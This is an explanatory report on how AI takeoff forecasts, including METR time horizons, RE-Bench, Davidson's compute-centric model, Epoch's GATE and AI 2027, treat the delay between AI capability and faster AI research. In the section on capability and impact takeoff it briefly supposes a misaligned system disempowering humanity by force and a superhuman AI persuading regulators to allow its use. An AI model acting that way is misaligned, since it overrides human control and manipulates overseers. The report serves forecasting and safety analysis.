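# How AI takeoff forecasts treat the delay between AI capability and faster AI research

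## From a benchmark score to faster research

A takeoff forecast estimates how quickly AI will go from partly automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. These forecasts are based on a feedback loop in which AI systems help people improve AI software, the better software produces more capable systems, and those systems help more. Frontier AI companies want this to happen. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. How fast the loop would run is much less clear, and several groups have built quantitative models to estimate it.

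All of these models face the same difficulty. Test scores are easy to observe, and the future speed of AI research is not, so the forecaster has to get from scores to speed through a chain of steps:

1. A model gets a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks.
2. The model has some ability on the real work of an AI company, which the score reflects imperfectly.
3. Researchers and engineers use the model for that work.
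4. Their total effective output, coding and everything else included, rises by some factor. This factor is the researcher uplift.
5. AI software (the algorithms and data that turn computing power, or "compute", into capable models) improves faster than it would have without AI help.
6. The company trains a new model that benefits from the improvements, and the new model gets a higher score.

A forecast that leaves out one of these steps still makes an assumption about it, usually that none of the gain is lost at that step and that it takes no time.

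### Two starting points: time horizon and RE-Bench

The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 software and research tasks, the shortest taking a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of them, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each model:

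probability of success = logistic( b × (log h − log t) )

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the logistic function returns one half. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. Horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model works, since agents usually finish much sooner than people. The estimates are also imprecise. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

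RE-Bench, which Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues released in 2024, is narrower and closer to the work that matters for takeoff. It consists of seven difficult tasks in machine-learning research engineering, each with a time rating of eight hours. A program scores every attempt on a continuous scale, which shows how far an agent is above or below a human expert. To include these tasks in the time horizon, Kwa and colleagues had to convert the scores to pass or fail, and they set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. One method in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to a widely read 2025 scenario, uses RE-Bench directly as its starting point. It estimates when models will saturate the benchmark (reach scores too high to be useful for comparing them), then adds the time needed to get from there to a system that can handle real-world tasks.

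That time is added because benchmark tasks are unusually tidy. They come with complete instructions and an automatic scorer, and they require no knowledge of an existing codebase. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on a small set of METR's own internal programming issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict. This suggests that a maintainer might finish a "two-hour" task in 7 to 24 minutes. The length of task AI can handle also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) guesses that by April 2026 AI could often complete easily checked tasks that take experts many months. For engineering tasks drawn at random from inside an AI company and weighted by value, it puts the break-even point with an engineer who knows the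 code at around five hours.

How much error this adds to a forecast depends on whether the discount changes over time. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) suggests that it may be a constant "messiness tax", meaning that real work shortens the tasks a model can handle by a fixed fraction. The METR data give some support to this, since agents did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. Even a constant discount causes a delay. If real-world horizons are a tenth of measured ones, and horizons double every seven months, then any given level of real ability arrives about 23 months after the benchmark suggests. Faster adoption would not shorten this delay, because the model cannot yet do the work.

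### Adoption lag and what resembles it

Adoption lag is the time between when an AI system can do a piece of work and when people use it for that work widely enough to speed up research. One test is to imagine that a company receives no new models for a year. If its research would still get faster, because engineers learn what to delegate and build better tools around the model they have, the company was in an adoption lag. Redwood Research attributes the rise in engineering speed at OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2026 partly to such adaptation and partly to better models.

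A bottleneck is a part of research that AI does not speed up. It limits the total speedup however long one waits, whereas a lag only delays the speedup.

The release gap is how far ahead a company's internal models are of its public ones, measured in time. It has the opposite effect from a lag, because a forecaster who looks only at public scores will underestimate how much help the company's researchers get from AI. In April 2026, Redwood Research guessed that the best public models had an 80% time horizon of a bit over an hour and the best internal ones a bit under two hours.

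Finally, the training delay is the time between finding a software improvement and having a trained model that benefits from it. Even a company with perfect adoption and no bottlenecks would have to wait for its training runs to finish. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) treats this delay as negligible, on the grounds that developers can apply better algorithms "almost immediately".

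Adoption lag can be hard to tell apart from a lack of ability. Suppose a company has a model with a high benchmark score, but nobody has yet given it the permissions and internal tools it needs to work on the company's codebase. Until someone does, the model contributes nothing. This delay is adoption lag if the model would do the work well once connected. But if it couldn't navigate a million lines of unfamiliar code, it never had the ability, and the benchmark score was misleading. An outside observer would see a high score and no speedup in both cases, which is part of why Chan and colleagues think it unclear how directly benchmark results translate into productivity.

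Or suppose a model writes code faster than anyone can review it. Whether the delay is a bottleneck or adoption lag depends on why humans do the reviewing. METR points out that tasks where reliability is critical and checking is hard need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating. If no available model can review code to that standard, human review is a bottleneck until a better model comes along. But if an existing model could do the review and only company rules or habit keep people in the job, the delay is adoption lag. In practice there will often be some of each, and a forecaster who sees only the queue of unreviewed code cannot tell how much of it would clear over time without a better model.

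An experiment that takes a week no matter how fast the code is written is a bottleneck. AI can reduce how often such experiments hold up research. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect very fast coders to catch bugs before a run starts, stop failed runs early and redesign experiments to be smaller. With these savings, they guess that coding about 100 times faster would make research 5 times faster. Teams would need some time to learn to work this way, which can add a lag to the bottleneck. If the week-long run trains the next model with improvements the researchers have already found, it is part of the training delay instead.

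### How much faster research goes

Once people are using the model, how much does faster coding help? Let β be the share of research time that went to coding before AI, g the coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up coding), and U the researcher uplift. Suppose AI speeds up nothing except coding. The most cautious formula in common use is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use for the gain from speeding up one part of a program:

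U = 1 / ( (1 − β) + β/g )

If a project takes ten days, five of them coding, and coding becomes ten times faster, the coding takes half a day and the other work still takes five days. The project finishes in 5.5 days, so U is 1.8. Even with infinitely fast coding, the project would take five days, so U can never exceed 2. U is lower still if part of the coding time is review that doesn't get faster. If review takes up one of the five coding days, the project takes 6.4 days and U is under 1.6.

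Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of everything else. Real researchers would probably respond to cheap code by writing more of it, for instance by testing five variants of an idea where they used to test one. Cobb-Douglas, a formula economists use for how inputs combine into output, allows for this. Output is code^β × other work^(1−β), and if other work stays constant the uplift is simply:

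U = g^β

With the same numbers, this formula gives the square root of 10, so a researcher who still spends half the time coding but produces ten times as much code does about 3.2 times as much research. The formula has no upper limit. Coding a million times faster would make the researcher a thousand times more productive, which is hard to believe because the researcher would still have to think about the results at the old speed.

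CES, short for constant elasticity of substitution, covers both formulas and the ground between them. Thomas Kwa, the first author of the time horizon paper, gives the uplift for researchers who divide their time in the best way:

U = [ β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β) ]^(1/(σ−1))

The elasticity σ expresses how well extra code can stand in for other work. At σ = 0 it cannot do so at all, as an extra left shoe is no use without a right one, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1 it becomes Cobb-Douglas. Anywhere below 1 the two kinds of work are complements and there is a ceiling on U; above 1 they are substitutes. With coding at half of research time, the researcher uplift comes out as follows:

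| | Coding 10x faster | Coding 100x faster | Coding instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amdahl's law (σ = 0) | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| CES with σ = 0.5 | 2.3x | 3.3x | 4x |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 3.2x | 10x | no limit |

The choice of σ matters little when the coding uplift is small but a great deal when it is large. Coding benchmarks cannot determine σ, because it depends on how much the extra code helps the research. The formula can also overstate the uplift if people divide their time poorly. Kwa mentions that they may spend too much time coding with AI because it is more fun than the alternatives.

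U is a serial speedup. A serial uplift of 3 means AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything three times faster, including meetings and thinking. A parallel uplift of 3 means it is as useful as having three times as many researchers of similar skill. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* notes that a parallel speedup is worth much less than a serial one of the same size. Extra people can pursue separate ideas at once, but they help little where each step depends on the result of the last. Both kinds of uplift differ from what workers tend to report when asked how much longer their current tasks would take without AI. People have already moved towards tasks that suit the tools, including low-value ones they would otherwise have skipped, so Redwood Research thinks that question might yield 3x to 20x where the serial speedup in engineering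 is 1.6x.

Faster researchers are still not the same as faster research, since they share a limited supply of chips for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a rough rule for this, another Cobb-Douglas formula but with labour and compute as the inputs:

R&D speedup = (serial researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45

The exponents add up to one, so doubling both labour speed and compute doubles progress. If compute stays fixed, only the labour term matters, and a 3.2x researcher uplift makes R&D 3.2^0.55, or about 1.9x, faster. The 1.8x uplift from Amdahl's law becomes 1.4x. Redwood Research offers the exponents as a best guess and considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the 1.9x figure anywhere between 1.4x and 2.2x. The rule is meant only for changes of less than about 30-fold.

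The functional form is as uncertain as the exponents. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the CES form, which allows research compute and labour to be complements. With an elasticity of 0.5 and Greenblatt's weights, the 3.2x uplift speeds up R&D by only 1.6x, and no amount of extra labour could push the speedup beyond 2.2x. Greenblatt leans towards Cobb-Douglas. He also adjusts for the part of AI progress that comes from larger training runs, which faster research does not enlarge. If two thirds of progress comes from algorithms, R&D at 1.9x the old speed means overall AI progress at about 1.6x.

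### Where time enters

So a tenfold gain in coding becomes a speedup of between 1.4x and 1.9x in R&D. These formulas treat bottlenecks carefully, but they leave out delay, because none of them includes a date or a duration. They convert a coding uplift at some moment into a research speedup at the same moment. A forecaster can choose Amdahl's law, the lowest exponent for labour and the strictest view of compute, and still have research accelerate on the day a capable model exists.

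Caution about the size of a speedup is no substitute for a lag, because the two affect the path of progress differently. Imagine two forecasters who agree that a model capable of tenfold faster coding arrives on 1 January. One uses Amdahl's law and no lag, and so has R&D running 1.4 times as fast from the first day. The other uses Cobb-Douglas and gets 1.9x, but thinks the company will need a year to put the model to use. After twelve months the cautious forecaster is well ahead, with 1.4 years' worth of progress against 1.0. The lead is gone by about month 21, and from then on the forecast with the delay is the faster one. (This ignores gradual adoption and the arrival of further models.)

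To add an adoption lag of length L to the formulas, one calculates the speedup at time t from the coding uplift that the models of time t − L made possible. Whether to add the lag depends on the source of the value of g. An uplift measured among working researchers already reflects adoption so far, so adding a lag would count the delay twice. But adoption isn't reflected in an uplift inferred from a time horizon or a RE-Bench score. METR says that converting a horizon into a speedup would require measuring how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand on tasks of a given length, using something like screen recordings or the logs of coding tools.

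## Economic models of task automation: Davidson's framework and GATE

Some takeoff models start from computing power rather than benchmark scores. They assume that AI can do a larger share of human work as developers train it with more compute, and they use growth economics to model the rest. Tom Davidson described one, the Full Takeoff Model, in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, wrote the code and ran the simulations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where anyone can rerun the model with other inputs.

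### How the Full Takeoff Model works

The central quantity is the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Software here means the efficiency of training algorithms relative to 2020. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, one FLOP (a single arithmetic operation) counts as ten. Each time step of the simulation then goes as follows:

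1. Effective compute determines the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do. Davidson weights each task by what people earned for it in 2020. His best guess is that training an AI to do all of them would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and training one to do 20% would take 10^32. He interpolates for the shares in between.
2. If there are enough chips to run the copies, AI takes over those tasks and people move to the rest.
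3. The tasks enter a CES production function, so the ones AI can't do hold back the total. One such function gives world output, and others give the amount of hardware and software research.
4. More research improves chips and algorithms, and a richer world spends more on training.
5. Effective compute rises, and in the next step AI can do more tasks.

The third step converts automation into speed. If AI automates a share x of tasks, the people who used to do them can work on the rest, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). AI workers may also far outnumber the people they replace, which raises output on the automated tasks, but the remaining tasks limit the overall gain. With Davidson's guess at the elasticity of substitution between tasks, unlimited AI labour could multiply output by at most 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half of all research tasks would therefore multiply research effort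 by between 2 and 8, and automating a fifth would multiply it by between 1.25 and 1.95. Software research is also limited by the physical compute it needs for experiments. In his summary post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that AI R&D would go about 1.3 times as fast with 20% of its cognitive tasks automated and 1.8 times as fast with 40%.

In Davidson's framework, the length of takeoff depends heavily on how much more effective training compute it takes to build AI that can do all tasks than AI that can do a fifth of them. Davidson calls this ratio the effective FLOP gap and puts it at 10,000, but the evidence for that number is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 100,000. The relation between brain size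 and IQ in humans suggests a gap closer to 100. He finds any ratio between 10 and 100,000,000 plausible.

With best-guess inputs, the simulation takes about 12 years to cross the gap if AI contributes nothing to research or the economy, and about 5 years with AI automation. A toy version of the model shows where the speedup comes from. Let x be the fraction of the way still to go. Without AI, x falls at a constant speed of 1. With AI, it falls at a speed of 1/x, so research is twice as fast at the halfway point. The last 80% then takes 0.8²/2 = 0.32 units of time instead of 0.8, a 2.5-fold reduction. Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy gives the same factor for the full simulation.

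Davidson and Epoch then ran the model 10,000 times, drawing inputs at random from the ranges he considered plausible. The main result was a median of about three years between AI that could readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Davidson also gives his personal estimates, which adjust for things the model leaves out.

| Years from 20% to 100% | General economy | Hardware and software R&D |
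|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 10th percentile | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Simulation, median | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Simulation, 90th percentile | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| Davidson's own 10th percentile | 0.3 | 1 |
| Davidson's own median | 3 | 5 |
| Davidson's own 90th percentile | 20 | 25 |

Davidson expects R&D to be easier to automate than the wider economy, but its takeoff is slower because it is measured from an earlier point. By the time AI can do a fifth of the work in the economy, it may already do well over a fifth of AI research, and the resulting speedup shortens only the economy's measured takeoff.

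These durations all depend on Davidson's high estimate of the compute needed for full automation. When he lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 FLOP to about 10^31, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years for the economy and 3.7 for R&D. A one-year delay would equal more than half of a 1.7-year takeoff, compared with a fifth of a 5-year one.

### What "readily" means

In the headline result, AI can "readily" perform a task if it is profitable for organisations to make the engineering and workflow changes that the AI needs to do the task in practice, and if they could make those changes "within 1 year if they made this one of their priorities". The full *Takeoff speeds report* adds that an AI does not qualify if people would first have to do a lot of work restructuring workflows and preparing suitable inputs for it.

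So the three years start when organisations could automate a fifth of cognitive work by spending up to a year on it, and end when they could do the same for all cognitive work. The AI need not be in use yet on either date. An organisation in a hurry starts using it up to a year after each date, and one with other priorities starts later.

In the simulation, AI labour counts towards output and research as soon as AI can readily automate a task and there are chips to run it on. The definition of "readily" allows a year of preparation, which the simulation skips, so simulated AI can start speeding up research as much as a year before even a determined company would have it working. Davidson's summary lists the lack of a lag between developing and deploying AI as one of the model's limitations. This omission is easy to overlook because the model does include a delay between hardware research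 and the production of better chips.

This is true of both the economy and AI R&D. Davidson considers the error large for the economy, and says the model's growth rates for world output are very probably too high as a result. But he expects only small lags in AI R&D and chip production, because customers don't see this work and he therefore expects fewer regulations and less backlash from people who distrust AI.

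In his personal estimates, Davidson makes takeoff about 30% longer in general to account for lags missing from the model. These include delays in using AI for AI research, the time people need to move to new work, and tasks such as gathering data. For a 4.3-year R&D takeoff, this adds about 1.3 years in total. His own median rises by less, to 5 years, partly because he gives more weight than the model does to a sudden jump in capabilities.

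Davidson's case for small lags in R&D is reasonable but incomplete, because customers and regulators are not the only sources of delay. An AI company doesn't need to win over customers before its own engineers use a model, but it still has to do the engineering and rearrange workflows, and the definition allows up to a year for that work. A one-year lag would also matter more as full automation approaches. In the median simulation, the doubling time for software efficiency is 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, 1.2 years when it is two years away, and 0.2 years when it is one year away. At that last pace, a lab with a one-year adoption lag would be doing its research with AI several doublings behind its best. However, AI of that quality could presumably do much of the integration work itself.

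The simulation without any AI help gives a rough limit on how much an adoption lag could lengthen takeoff. If the lag were so long that AI never contributed, the best-guess takeoff would take 12 years instead of 5. With any shorter lag, it should take between 5 and 12 years.

The definition also narrows the gap. Automating part of a job is hard because the tasks depend on each other and are arranged for one person with full context. Businesses usually get around this by redesigning the work, often over decades. The definition allows at most a year of changes, so an AI that can readily do 20% of tasks must already be quite capable, and the step from there to 100% is smaller. Davidson therefore used a narrower gap than he otherwise would have, which makes takeoff faster.

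A faster takeoff in this sense can mean that full automation comes later. For a given difficulty of building AI that can do everything, a narrow gap means that useful AI arrives late and has little time to help with research. When Davidson experimented with the model, shortening takeoff by two years delayed full automation by three. Practical obstacles to using weaker AI can therefore both shorten takeoff and delay its end.

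### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson calls the headline result a capability takeoff because it measures what AI could do. An impact takeoff is the time from AI having a significant effect on the world to its having a transformative one. The *Takeoff speeds report* suggests measuring it by economic growth, for instance as the time from 5% annual growth in world output to 20%. Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably more important than capability takeoff and also harder to forecast, because it depends on regulation, physical equipment and the effort of integrating AI as well as on AI's abilities.

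The two are related through the adoption lag at either end:

impact takeoff = capability takeoff + (lag at the end − lag at the start)

A constant lag between AI capability and deployment delays AI's impact without changing how long impact takeoff lasts, but a shrinking lag makes impact takeoff faster than capability takeoff. Suppose AI becomes able to do 20% of tasks in 2030, and firms need four years to put it to use. By 2033 AI can do all tasks, and it fits into existing workflows so well that firms need only two years to deploy it. The first impact comes in 2034 and the full impact in 2035, so capability takeoff lasts three years and impact takeoff lasts one. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation prevents almost all economic impact until a misaligned system disempowers humanity by force, and nearly all of the impact arrives at once.

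Davidson does not expect the lag to shrink in the ordinary economy if AI is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he estimates that the capability takeoff will take about three years, but that going from actual use of AI in 20% of economic tasks to use in more than 95% will take about ten. By the formula, the lag would have to grow by roughly seven years. He argues that new technologies such as computers took decades to show up in economic growth, that workers and organisations will try to block AI that threatens to replace them, and that people will be most reluctant to hand over the last and most important decisions. He is not confident in this, because companies might keep their AI for their own research until it is superhuman and then release it everywhere, and a superhuman AI might persuade regulators to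 allow its use.

For AI R&D, Davidson expects impact takeoff to match capability takeoff "fairly closely", because regulation is weaker there and AI companies have strong reasons to use their own systems. The simulation does not test this judgement about the lag, but the dates depend on it. The formula takes the capability dates as given, which is reasonable when the lag affects law firms or hospitals. But a lag in AI research slows the development of the next system, which moves the capability dates back.

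People who care about warning signs might measure the time from an AI impact to an AI capability. Davidson's example is the time from AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to world output to AI that could kill everyone if it wanted to. Adoption lags delay the impact but not the capability. He thinks this interval could be many years shorter than the model suggests, and possibly negative, in which case the dangerous system would exist before AI added that much to output.

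### GATE: investment drives software progress

Epoch's own model, *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), keeps Davidson's link between effective compute and automation and builds a fuller economy around it. One module turns investment in chips, hardware research and software research into effective compute. A second turns effective compute into automation. The share of tasks that AI can do stays at its initial level up to a threshold, then rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute until it reaches 100%. For each task AI can do, the compute available to run it determines the number of "digital workers":

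digital workers on a task = compute assigned to the task / compute one digital worker needs

The third module combines human workers, digital workers and capital to produce world output. An imaginary planner divides this output between consumption and investment in chips, research and ordinary capital to maximise the value of consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how automation will unfold, so it can build up chips for AI systems that do not exist yet. Real companies have to find out what a model can do before they reorganise their work to use it.

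The equation for software research shows how far GATE is from the models of AI companies in this report:

growth rate of software efficiency = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

S is software efficiency relative to the start of 2025, I is annual spending on software research, and θ is a constant that fits the equation to recent growth of about 70% a year. The exponent φ makes further gains harder to find as software improves, and λ sets how much extra spending helps. AI labour does not appear in the equation, so AI speeds up software research only indirectly, when automation makes the world richer and the planner spends some of the added wealth on research. GATE therefore does not model researcher uplift or any delay in an AI company's use of a coding model.

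Erdil and colleagues give three reasons for using investment as the input. First, they do not have to track human and AI labour separately. Second, users who believe that human researchers will remain a bottleneck can represent this by lowering λ. Third, they argue that as AI takes over more of the research, total spending becomes a better measure of effort than the number of people.

The third reason is a good one, but the default value of λ does not reflect it. Epoch starts from 0.4, an estimate of the return to human labour in work on the chess program Stockfish, and multiplies it by 0.35 because spending turns imperfectly into research labour. The result is 0.14, so ten times the spending makes software improve only about 1.4 times as fast. If research effort grew in proportion to software efficiency, as it might when the software itself does the research, progress would speed up as long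 as λ was greater than φ, which has a default of 0.32. The default λ is below that threshold, although the original labour estimate of 0.4 is above it. The factor of 0.35 describes how spending turns into research labour now, and it might be much closer to 1 if money could buy unlimited copies of an AI researcher. Users can explore this case by raising λ, which the model allows up to 1, but the default values largely rule out a feedback loop in software.

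GATE also puts a ceiling on software efficiency, by default at 10,000 times its 2025 level. (The parameter table has 10,000, while the heading of the accompanying explanation has 100,000.) The ceiling slows progress long before software reaches it, because the growth rate gets multiplied by

(log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S_0)

where S_max is the ceiling and S_0 the starting level. With a ceiling of 10,000, a hundredfold improvement covers half the distance on a logarithmic scale, so growth is half of what it would otherwise be.

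Epoch thinks AI software probably has a ceiling because some standard algorithms already match a proven lower limit on running time. Its reasons for the level of the ceiling are weaker. Erdil and colleagues call the number highly speculative and offer three rough arguments. First, the minimum size of a network that could fit a standard image dataset implies that a leading image model might have been trainable with 10 billion times less compute. Second, comparing a human's learning up to the age of 30 with Davidson's estimate for human-level AI suggests a factor of a trillion. Third, algorithms improved about 10,000-fold in the decade from 2014, and Erdil and colleagues think another such improvement is more likely than not. Only the third argument supports the default. The other two point to ceilings above 100 million, the top of the permitted range.

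### The frictions in GATE

GATE's main frictions slow the building of chips and other capital. Extra chips cost more when the planner wants them quickly, because suppliers have to expand too, and a new chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production. Ordinary capital has a similar but milder adjustment cost. Its extra cost grows with the square of the investment rate, while the default exponent for compute is 4. If both formulas use an adjustment timescale of one year and each stock expands at 100% a year, ordinary capital costs 1.5 times its normal price and compute 3.75 times. Chips also wear out or become obsolete at about 30% a year, and the heat from computers limits total compute on Earth. The adjustment costs spread the growth of compute over more years, which slows both the training of more capable systems and the supply of digital workers.

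GATE has two versions of what happens to displaced workers. By default, people whose tasks AI takes over move immediately, and at no cost, to tasks it can't do. In the alternative, they never work again. The choice matters partway through automation. Suppose AI has taken over half of all tasks, digital workers are abundant and capital is fixed. With GATE's default elasticities, output is about 3.1 times its old level if workers move and 2 times if they don't. The difference disappears once AI can do everything, which may be why Epoch expects the choice to affect the overall path of growth only modestly. Retraining that takes two years falls between the two versions, and Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that they leave such cases out.

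Two optional additions to GATE make its planner more cautious. One makes the planner underestimate how productive research is, to imitate companies that capture only part of the benefit of their discoveries. The planner then underinvests, and hardware and software improve more slowly. The other makes the planner unsure whether automation will reach 100% or level off below it, so the planner invests less or waits for more evidence before investing. A firm may similarly delay reorganising until it has seen what AI can do, but the planner's hesitation only reduces spending on AI and doesn't affect how soon the economy uses the AI it has.

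These frictions do not include an adoption lag. The planner can assign digital workers to a task in the same period that training makes AI able to do it. A period is a year by default, so the model could not show a lag of a few months. One could easily add a longer lag by letting the planner automate only tasks that AI could already do some years earlier. In runs where chips are scarce, this might change little at first, since the planner would not have enough digital workers for every task anyway. This lag would delay only the use of AI in the economy. To study a lag inside AI companies, one would first have to add AI labour to the equation for software research.

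## Speedups assigned to milestones: AI 2027

The two forecasts published with the AI 2027 scenario start from a series of increasingly capable AI systems, rather than from the share of tasks that AI can do, as Davidson's framework and GATE do. They assign each system an AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software would improve with AI help than without it, given a fixed supply of compute. With a multiplier of 5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in five weeks without AI.

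The first system in the series is the superhuman coder (SC), which can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, but faster and more cheaply. The definition requires that 5% of the company's compute be enough to run 30 times as many agents as the company has human research engineers, with each agent finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. Coding here includes implementing experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

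AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, by Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and a team of professional forecasters at FutureSearch, estimates when the first SC will arrive. The *Takeoff Forecast*, by Kokotajlo and Lifland, takes the scenario's SC date of March 2027 as given and estimates how long it would take to get from SC to superintelligence.

### From RE-Bench to a superhuman coder

The *Timelines Forecast* uses two methods. The simpler one extends METR's time horizon trend, starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and doubling it about every 4.5 months until it is long enough for an SC. Jurkovic's median estimate of the required horizon is a month and a half of work. Lifland's is ten years, because he raises the requirement to account for METR's tasks being much tidier than real ones.

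Lifland puts more weight on the other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It begins with the date when AI saturates RE-Bench. The forecasters count the benchmark as saturated when AI averages 1.5 on five of its seven tasks. They think the best human would average about that with eight hours per task. A curve fitted to past scores reaches 1.5 in 2026, but instead of using the curve directly, the simulation uses a range of dates from each forecaster. Jurkovic's 80% interval runs from August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's from September 2025 to January 2031.

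An AI that saturates RE-Bench would still be well short of a superhuman coder (SC), so the forecasters list the remaining gaps and estimate how long each would take to close. They measure this time in months of AI progress at the 2024 rate. The table gives their medians, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Gap | What the AI must now handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
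| Time horizon | Month-long projects, with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | Codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops | No tests, and only a vague description of the goal | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
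| Specialization | The exact projects that AI companies work on | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Other | Unknown difficulties | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The last row is only a rough guide to the total. These distributions have long upper tails, so the median of the sum is higher than the sum of the medians.

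The simulation then works out how many calendar months it takes to make that much progress. Jurkovic guesses that the AI tools of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster than it would have been without them. By the time AI saturates RE-Bench, he expects algorithmic progress to be 5% to 60% faster than in 2024, and Lifland roughly agrees. For the SC itself, Jurkovic's median multiplier is 5.5 and Lifland's is 8.5. Between these points the multiplier rises exponentially with the share of the total gap that AI has crossed. Only half of AI progress in 2024 came from algorithms, and the half that came from compute doesn't speed up, so:

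rate of AI progress = (multiplier + 1) / 2

When Lifland's multiplier reaches 8.5, each calendar month therefore brings 4.75 months of progress at the 2024 rate. With his medians, and a multiplier that starts at about 1.17 when AI saturates RE-Bench, the 42.5 months take about 26 calendar months. (This ignores the slower growth in compute and research staff that the simulation assumes from about 2028.)

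In April 2025, this method gave a median SC date of December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. All three then moved their dates to 2030, 2028 and 2033 respectively to allow for factors outside the model.

Lifland revised both methods in May 2025. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 with the time horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 with the benchmarks and gaps method. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns. The revised model assumes, as Davidson's does, that each doubling of total research effort yields the same amount of progress. This change added 13 months to the first method's median and 8 to the second's. He also changed the assumptions about how the time horizon trend speeds up, and the schedules for growth in staff and compute.

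### The adoption lag that the forecasters mention

The summary of the benchmarks-and-gaps method says that after the gap-crossing step, the forecasters "add other potential slowdowns (e.g. adoption lag)" and account for the release gap. The published list of other factors has entries for slower growth in compute and staff, the release gap, and the speedups on the way to an SC, but not for adoption lag. None of the seven May 2025 changes that Lifland lists adds an entry for it.

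The simulation code, which uvafan published as *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, lets anyone rerun the forecast with other inputs. In the main loop of the original benchmarks-and-gaps program, the multiplier at each moment depends on the share of the gap crossed by then, so research speeds up as soon as the AI improves. A forecaster could still have allowed for a lag through another input, such as the gap for unknown difficulties, or by moving the final date later. But the written reasons for the gap sizes concern what AI can do and do not mention the time people need to start using it.

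Lifland and Jurkovic estimate the release gap at a median of 1.2 months, with an 80% interval of 0.25 to 6 months. They subtract it from the forecast date because their benchmark data come from public models. Their only explicit adjustment for deployment therefore makes the date earlier.

An adoption lag would delay the SC date by less than the lag's full length. The milestone depends on what the AI can do, so a lag delays it only by reducing the help that researchers get from earlier systems. As in Davidson's model, the delay can't exceed the time that help saves, which is about 16 months in the worked example with Lifland's medians. The saving is larger in the full simulation, where switching off AI's help makes Lifland's original median at least two years later.

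The forecast's multipliers account for adoption to different degrees because they come from different kinds of estimate. Jurkovic's 3% to 30% is a guess about the effect of tools people were using, so it reflects adoption up to that point. His figure for RE-Bench saturation may also reflect adoption, since it is a guess about how fast algorithms will improve at that time. But the figure for the SC draws on the *Takeoff Forecast*, which assumes that the company has already integrated the system into its research. The simulation moves from the first kind of estimate to the second, so it leaves out more of the adoption lag as AI approaches an SC.

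Of the gaps in the table, the specialization gap is the closest to integration. It covers the step from general software projects to the ones an AI company pursues, and Jurkovic estimates that it is very short because fine-tuning a model for a company's internal tasks seems easy. But it is still a gap in ability, so it doesn't include the time engineers might need to work out what to delegate to a model already suited to the company's projects.

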